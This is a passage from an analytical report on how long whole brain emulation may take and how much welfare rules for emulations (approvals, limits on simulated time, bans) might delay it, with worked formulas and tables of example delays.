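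The results depended heavily on which historical data Sandberg used for the price of computing.

| | Main data | Alternative data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation arrives at all | 2064 | 2059 |
| Hardware comes last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% |
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |

In a third version, computing power grew at its slower long-term rate without levelling off. The median arrival date moved to 2115, and hardware was usually the last technology to be ready.

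Sandberg advised taking the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they largely reflected the author's guesses. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the formula is still useful for estimating delays.

### Newer forecasts

More recent forecasts for human emulation range from the late 2040s to 2125. Schons gives deliberately optimistic dates and assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it reports on the project that Schons led, so it adds little independent support.

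Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of* (2025) and found much longer timelines. On Metaculus, a forecasting site open to the public, 173 forecasters have made predictions on the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019).

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Fly or fish in 3–8 years | 2030s, or up to ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
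| Neuroscientists, 50% chance | Worm by 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Neuroscientists, 10% and 90% chance | Worm by 2035 and 2055 | 2045 and 2095 | 2075 and 2200 |
| Metaculus | – | – | November 2073 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about a model whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's, whereas Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic ones without any particular person's memories. The survey also has weaknesses. Only 7% of the conference attendees and 12% of the memory specialists contacted responded, and the available answers jumped from 2095 to 2125. Still, Schons's dates are probably best treated as what could happen with generous funding and few setbacks.

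The delay from a welfare rule is easier to estimate than the date of the first emulation, because most delays depend only on the gaps between H, S and N. If all three dates move 20 years later, a rule that adds three years to one step still delays completion by the same amount. Bans with fixed start and end dates are an exception.

### Adding time to neuroscience

Suppose the computer will be ready in 2050, the scan in 2045 and the neuroscience in 2048. The emulation arrives in 2050, and the neuroscience has two years of slack. A rule that adds three years to the neuroscience moves N to 2051, so it delays the emulation by only one year. In general, if a rule adds d years to a step:

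delay = d − slack, or zero if the slack is longer than d

Nobody knows how much slack neuroscience will have, but we can put limits on the average delay. Let P be the probability that neuroscience would come last without the rule. In those cases, the rule delays the emulation by the full d years. In all other cases, the delay is between zero and d, so the average is between P × d and d. In Sandberg's main results, P is 35%, so a rule that added three years would cause an average delay of between about one and three years.

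Rules that add little time tend to be near the bottom of this range, because the slack is often longer than the time they add. For example, suppose that whenever neuroscience does not come last, its slack is equally likely to be any length up to 20 years. If a rule adds d years, and d is no more than 20, the average delay is then P × d + (1 − P) × d²/40.

| Chance that neuroscience comes last | Average delay if a rule adds 3 years | Average delay if a rule adds 10 years |
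|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.2 years | 5.1 years |
| 51% | 1.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 70% | 2.2 years | 7.8 years |

The ten-year addition causes more than three times as much delay as the three-year one because it more often outlasts the slack.

### Is neuroscience more likely to come last now?

Welfare restrictions would probably cause a longer delay than Sandberg's model implies, because computers have become less of an obstacle than he assumed, while experimental data are still scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues describe existing models as "severely data-constrained". They expect memory and the links between chips to limit simulations of mammals, but money can solve much of that problem.

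*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running a human emulation in real time would take 10,000–40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and cost $20,000–80,000 per hour. At $40,000 per hour, the largest budget in Sandberg's model would pay for 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. A well-funded project could therefore already afford the computing, but the estimate depends on efficient software that nobody has tested on an accurate human emulation.

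The survey also suggests that the neuroscience will take a long time. The median respondent gave a 62% chance that an emulation would be possible in theory if researchers had recordings from the same brain before preserving it, and a 40% chance if they had recordings only from other members of the species. Many neuroscientists evidently doubt that a scan and general knowledge of neurons would be enough, but current methods are far from able to record a whole human brain in detail.

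But if an emulation needs much more biological detail than the cost estimate assumes, hardware could still be the last part to be ready. Scanning could also be last, since nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain. Around 70% seems a more reasonable value for P than 35%, but this is a rough judgement.

A higher P could also leave regulators less prepared. Sandberg points out that if hardware comes last, researchers will emulate smaller animals well before they can emulate people, which gives plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could happen suddenly after years of little apparent progress. Regulators might then have no procedure, and their first decisions could be slow.

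### Final validation has no slack

Sandberg's model includes validation methods in N. This hides an important difference, because a welfare rule would barely affect most neuroscience but could greatly slow the testing of a complete model. A better formula for this purpose treats final validation separately:

T = max(H, S, N) + V

V is the time needed to test and correct the complete emulation. N is now the date when neuroscientists can produce a first full version, which would usually be earlier than the date in Sandberg's model. Keeping Sandberg's date would count some of the testing twice.

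If V is two years in the earlier example, the emulation is finished in 2052. Adding three years to V delays it by the full three years, to 2055, while adding three years to N would delay it by only one. Human-scale runs can't begin until the computer, the scan and the fitted model are ready, so a delay to these runs can't overlap with time spent waiting for another input.

Paperwork doesn't have to cause a delay, because a team can apply for permission before it is ready to run anything. If it applies in 2049 and gets an answer in two months, the approval causes no delay. Only waiting after all the inputs are ready adds time to V.

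A team might also be able to start some tests early. If the scan and neuroscience were ready in 2048, the team could run short tests on a slower machine instead of waiting until 2050 for a faster one, as long as the model fitted in the slower machine's memory. A rule could then delay these early tests somewhat without delaying emulation, but any delay to later tests would still delay it.

### When a human scan waits for a mouse

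Tests on mice could delay a human emulation much earlier, if researchers refuse to scan a human brain until a mouse emulation has passed its tests. The date of the finished human scan then becomes:

S = max(R, M) + L

R is when the scanning equipment is ready, M is when the mouse emulation passes, and L is how long the human scan takes, including tracing the neurons.

Suppose the equipment is ready in 2037, the team tests its mouse emulation from 2034 to 2036, and the human scan takes eight years. The scan then finishes in 2045, as before. The mouse tests could finish one year late without delaying the start of the scan, and the scan could finish five years late without delaying the first human run. A rule could therefore add up to six years to the mouse tests without delaying the first human run. If it added ten, that run would be four years late.

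This slack could easily disappear. If the computer were ready in 2040 and the neuroscience in 2042, the human scan would come last, in 2045. Adding ten years to the mouse tests would then delay the human emulation by nine years. The delay could also be longer if the neuroscientists needed results from the mouse to finish the human model.

The survey's median dates for mouse and human emulation are 60 years apart. This gap does not prove that mouse emulation could be delayed without delaying human emulation, because some of that time might be needed for work on the human brain that cannot start until the mouse emulation succeeds.

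Spending more on scanning could recover some of the lost time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years, if engineers can combine today's fastest light microscopes with finer tissue preparation. An eight-year scan would need 2,000 microscopes, and a four-year scan would need 4,000. At current prices, the extra 2,000 would cost $350–500 million. If a rule delayed the mouse tests until 2046, a four-year scan would still finish by 2050, so the human emulation would not be late. The faster scan would also need more technicians and laboratory space, but the added cost would be small compared with the tens of billions of dollars Schons expects the first human emulation to cost.

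### Comparing rules on a path of decades

The comparison below uses the same example, with invented figures for the tests. All dates refer to the start of the year. The last input arrives in 2050, and without a welfare rule the team needs two years for 50 successive rounds of testing and correction. Each round uses ten simulated hours on a computer that runs in real time, so the computing takes 500 hours in total and would cost $20 million at $40,000 per hour. The rules in the table apply only to human runs.

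| Rule | Delay in this example | Delay with a different assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One two-month approval for the whole programme | Two months, or none if the team applies early | Ten months if the decision takes a year and the team applies two months early |
| A two-month approval for each of the 50 rounds | 100 months (eight years and four months) | 20 months with only ten rounds |
| At most 100 simulated hours per year | About two years and five months | None if the computer runs at 1/120 of real speed |
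| A ban from 2030 to 2040 | None | Five years if the last input arrives in 2035 |
| A ban from 2050 to 2060 | Ten years | Five years if the last input arrives in 2055 |

#### Approvals

Requiring an approval for every round would cause far more delay than requiring one for the whole programme, even though each decision takes the same two months. The team could obtain the first approval in advance, which would reduce the total to 98 months. It couldn't obtain the later approvals in advance if each application depended on the results of the previous run.

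The delay depends heavily on the number of rounds. With 200 rounds, the approvals alone would take more than 33 years. Only decisions that must come one after another add to the delay, so a team that tested 20 corrections at the same time under one approval would wait only once. If each approval covered ten rounds, 50 rounds would need five approvals and the delay would be ten months.

Two months is close to the EU's deadline of 40 working days for decisions on animal research projects. If regulators took the full extension of 15 working days every time, each decision would take 11 weeks, and 50 decisions made one after another would take about ten and a half years.

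Applying the same rule to mice would cause a smaller delay. Fifty two-month approvals would add 100 months to the mouse tests, but the schedule has 72 months of slack for those tests, so the human emulation would be 28 months late. If the rule covered both mice and humans, the total delay would be 128 months, or more than ten and a half years.

#### Limits on simulated time

With an allowance of 100 simulated hours per year, the team could complete ten rounds in about five months and would then have to wait for its next allowance. It would receive its fifth allowance after four years and finish about five months later. An allowance of at least 250 hours per year would cause no delay, because the team would never use it up.

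A computer running at 1/120 of real-time speed would be too slow to use up this allowance. It would take almost seven years to simulate the 500 hours even without a rule.

Limits on simulated time are therefore likely to matter most if neuroscience or scanning comes last. Sandberg calculated how many human emulations $1 million would pay for when the first one arrived. If hardware came last, it would pay for at most one, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. If neuroscience or scanning came last, it would often pay for many more, because computers would have kept improving while the other work continued. Teams could then afford many long tests, and the rule, rather than the hardware, would limit their testing.

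A limit on the length of each run could prevent some tests rather than delay them. Under an annual limit of 100 hours, a team could spread a week-long memory test over two years by saving the model's state and resuming later. If the rule instead limited every run to 24 simulated hours and counted a resumed run as the same run, the team could never complete the test. It would have to either persuade regulators to change the rule or accept an emulation whose long-term memory nobody had checked.

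#### Bans

A ban's timing can matter more than its length. The ban from 2030 to 2040 would not delay the human emulation because the team would have nothing to run until 2050. If the ban covered mice, the mouse tests would finish in 2042 instead of 2036, which is the latest they could finish without delaying the human emulation.

A ban until 2050, the date Metzinger proposes, would also have no effect in this example if it covered only human runs. If it also covered mice, the team would finish its mouse tests in 2052, its human scan in 2060 and the human emulation in 2062, ten years late. Doubling the number of microscopes would cut the delay to six years.

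These results depend on when researchers would otherwise be ready. If Schons's dates are right, a ban until 2050 could delay mouse emulations by more than a decade. But the median neuroscientist in the survey gave only a 10% chance of a mouse emulation by 2045. If that estimate is closer to the truth, the ban would probably expire before anyone had a mouse model accurate enough to be worth validating.

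Delays from different rules can overlap, so the total delay may be shorter than their sum. For example, a team could apply for approval during the last two months of a ban and start as soon as the ban ended. A limit on simulated time might also cause little extra delay if a team already spent most of each year waiting for approvals.

### If advanced AI shortens the work to about a year

The same rules could have very different effects if AI greatly speeds up the research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers what would happen if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and took over the analysis, software and experimental design. The remaining work would mostly be physical, and would largely have to be done one step at a time.

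| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Work out how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and validate a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months |

The memo puts the total at roughly six months at the very best and says it could easily exceed 12. This estimate excludes final validation of the human emulation. The memo notes that a cautious project might want to emulate other species, such as monkeys, before scanning a human.

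This schedule depends on very optimistic assumptions about equipment. If a human scan takes 16,000 microscope-years, finishing it in three months would require 64,000 microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist, plus enough workers or robots to prepare the tissue. Given the physical limits on processing tissue, a schedule of several years seems more likely, even with extremely capable AI. The shorter schedule is still worth considering because a small delay could matter much more under it.

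Suppose the neuron experiments take six months, the mouse tests three and the human scan three, for a total of 12 months. A two-month wait before the mouse tests would make the project 17% longer. If the whole project took only six months, the same wait would make it a third longer. If it took 25 years, the wait would add less than 1%.

A team might still avoid the wait by applying while the neuron experiments were under way. Repeated approvals would be harder to avoid. The memo assumes, optimistically, that researchers could build, test and improve their methods in two-month cycles. A two-month approval in each cycle would double the cycle's length. Fifty such approvals in a row would add 100 months to a 12-month project. However, AI might find most faults in part-models, which would reduce the number of rounds.

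Faster computers would also make a limit on simulated time more important. The memo estimates that human emulations could run at up to about five times real speed. At that speed, a team could simulate a week in 34 hours and would use up a yearly allowance of 100 simulated hours in 20 hours.

The ban from 2030 to 2040 caused no delay on the slow path, even when it covered mice, but it could cause a long one if advanced AI sped up the research. If superintelligent AI arrived in 2035 and the neuron experiments took six months, a team could have a mouse model ready by the middle of that year and would then have to wait four and a half years to run it.

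The delay might be shorter if the equipment were late. If the microscopes in the 12-month example took three years to build, the team could finish its mouse tests after nine months but could not start the human scan until month 36. The mouse tests could then run 27 months late without delaying the scan, which is enough time for 13 two-month approvals.
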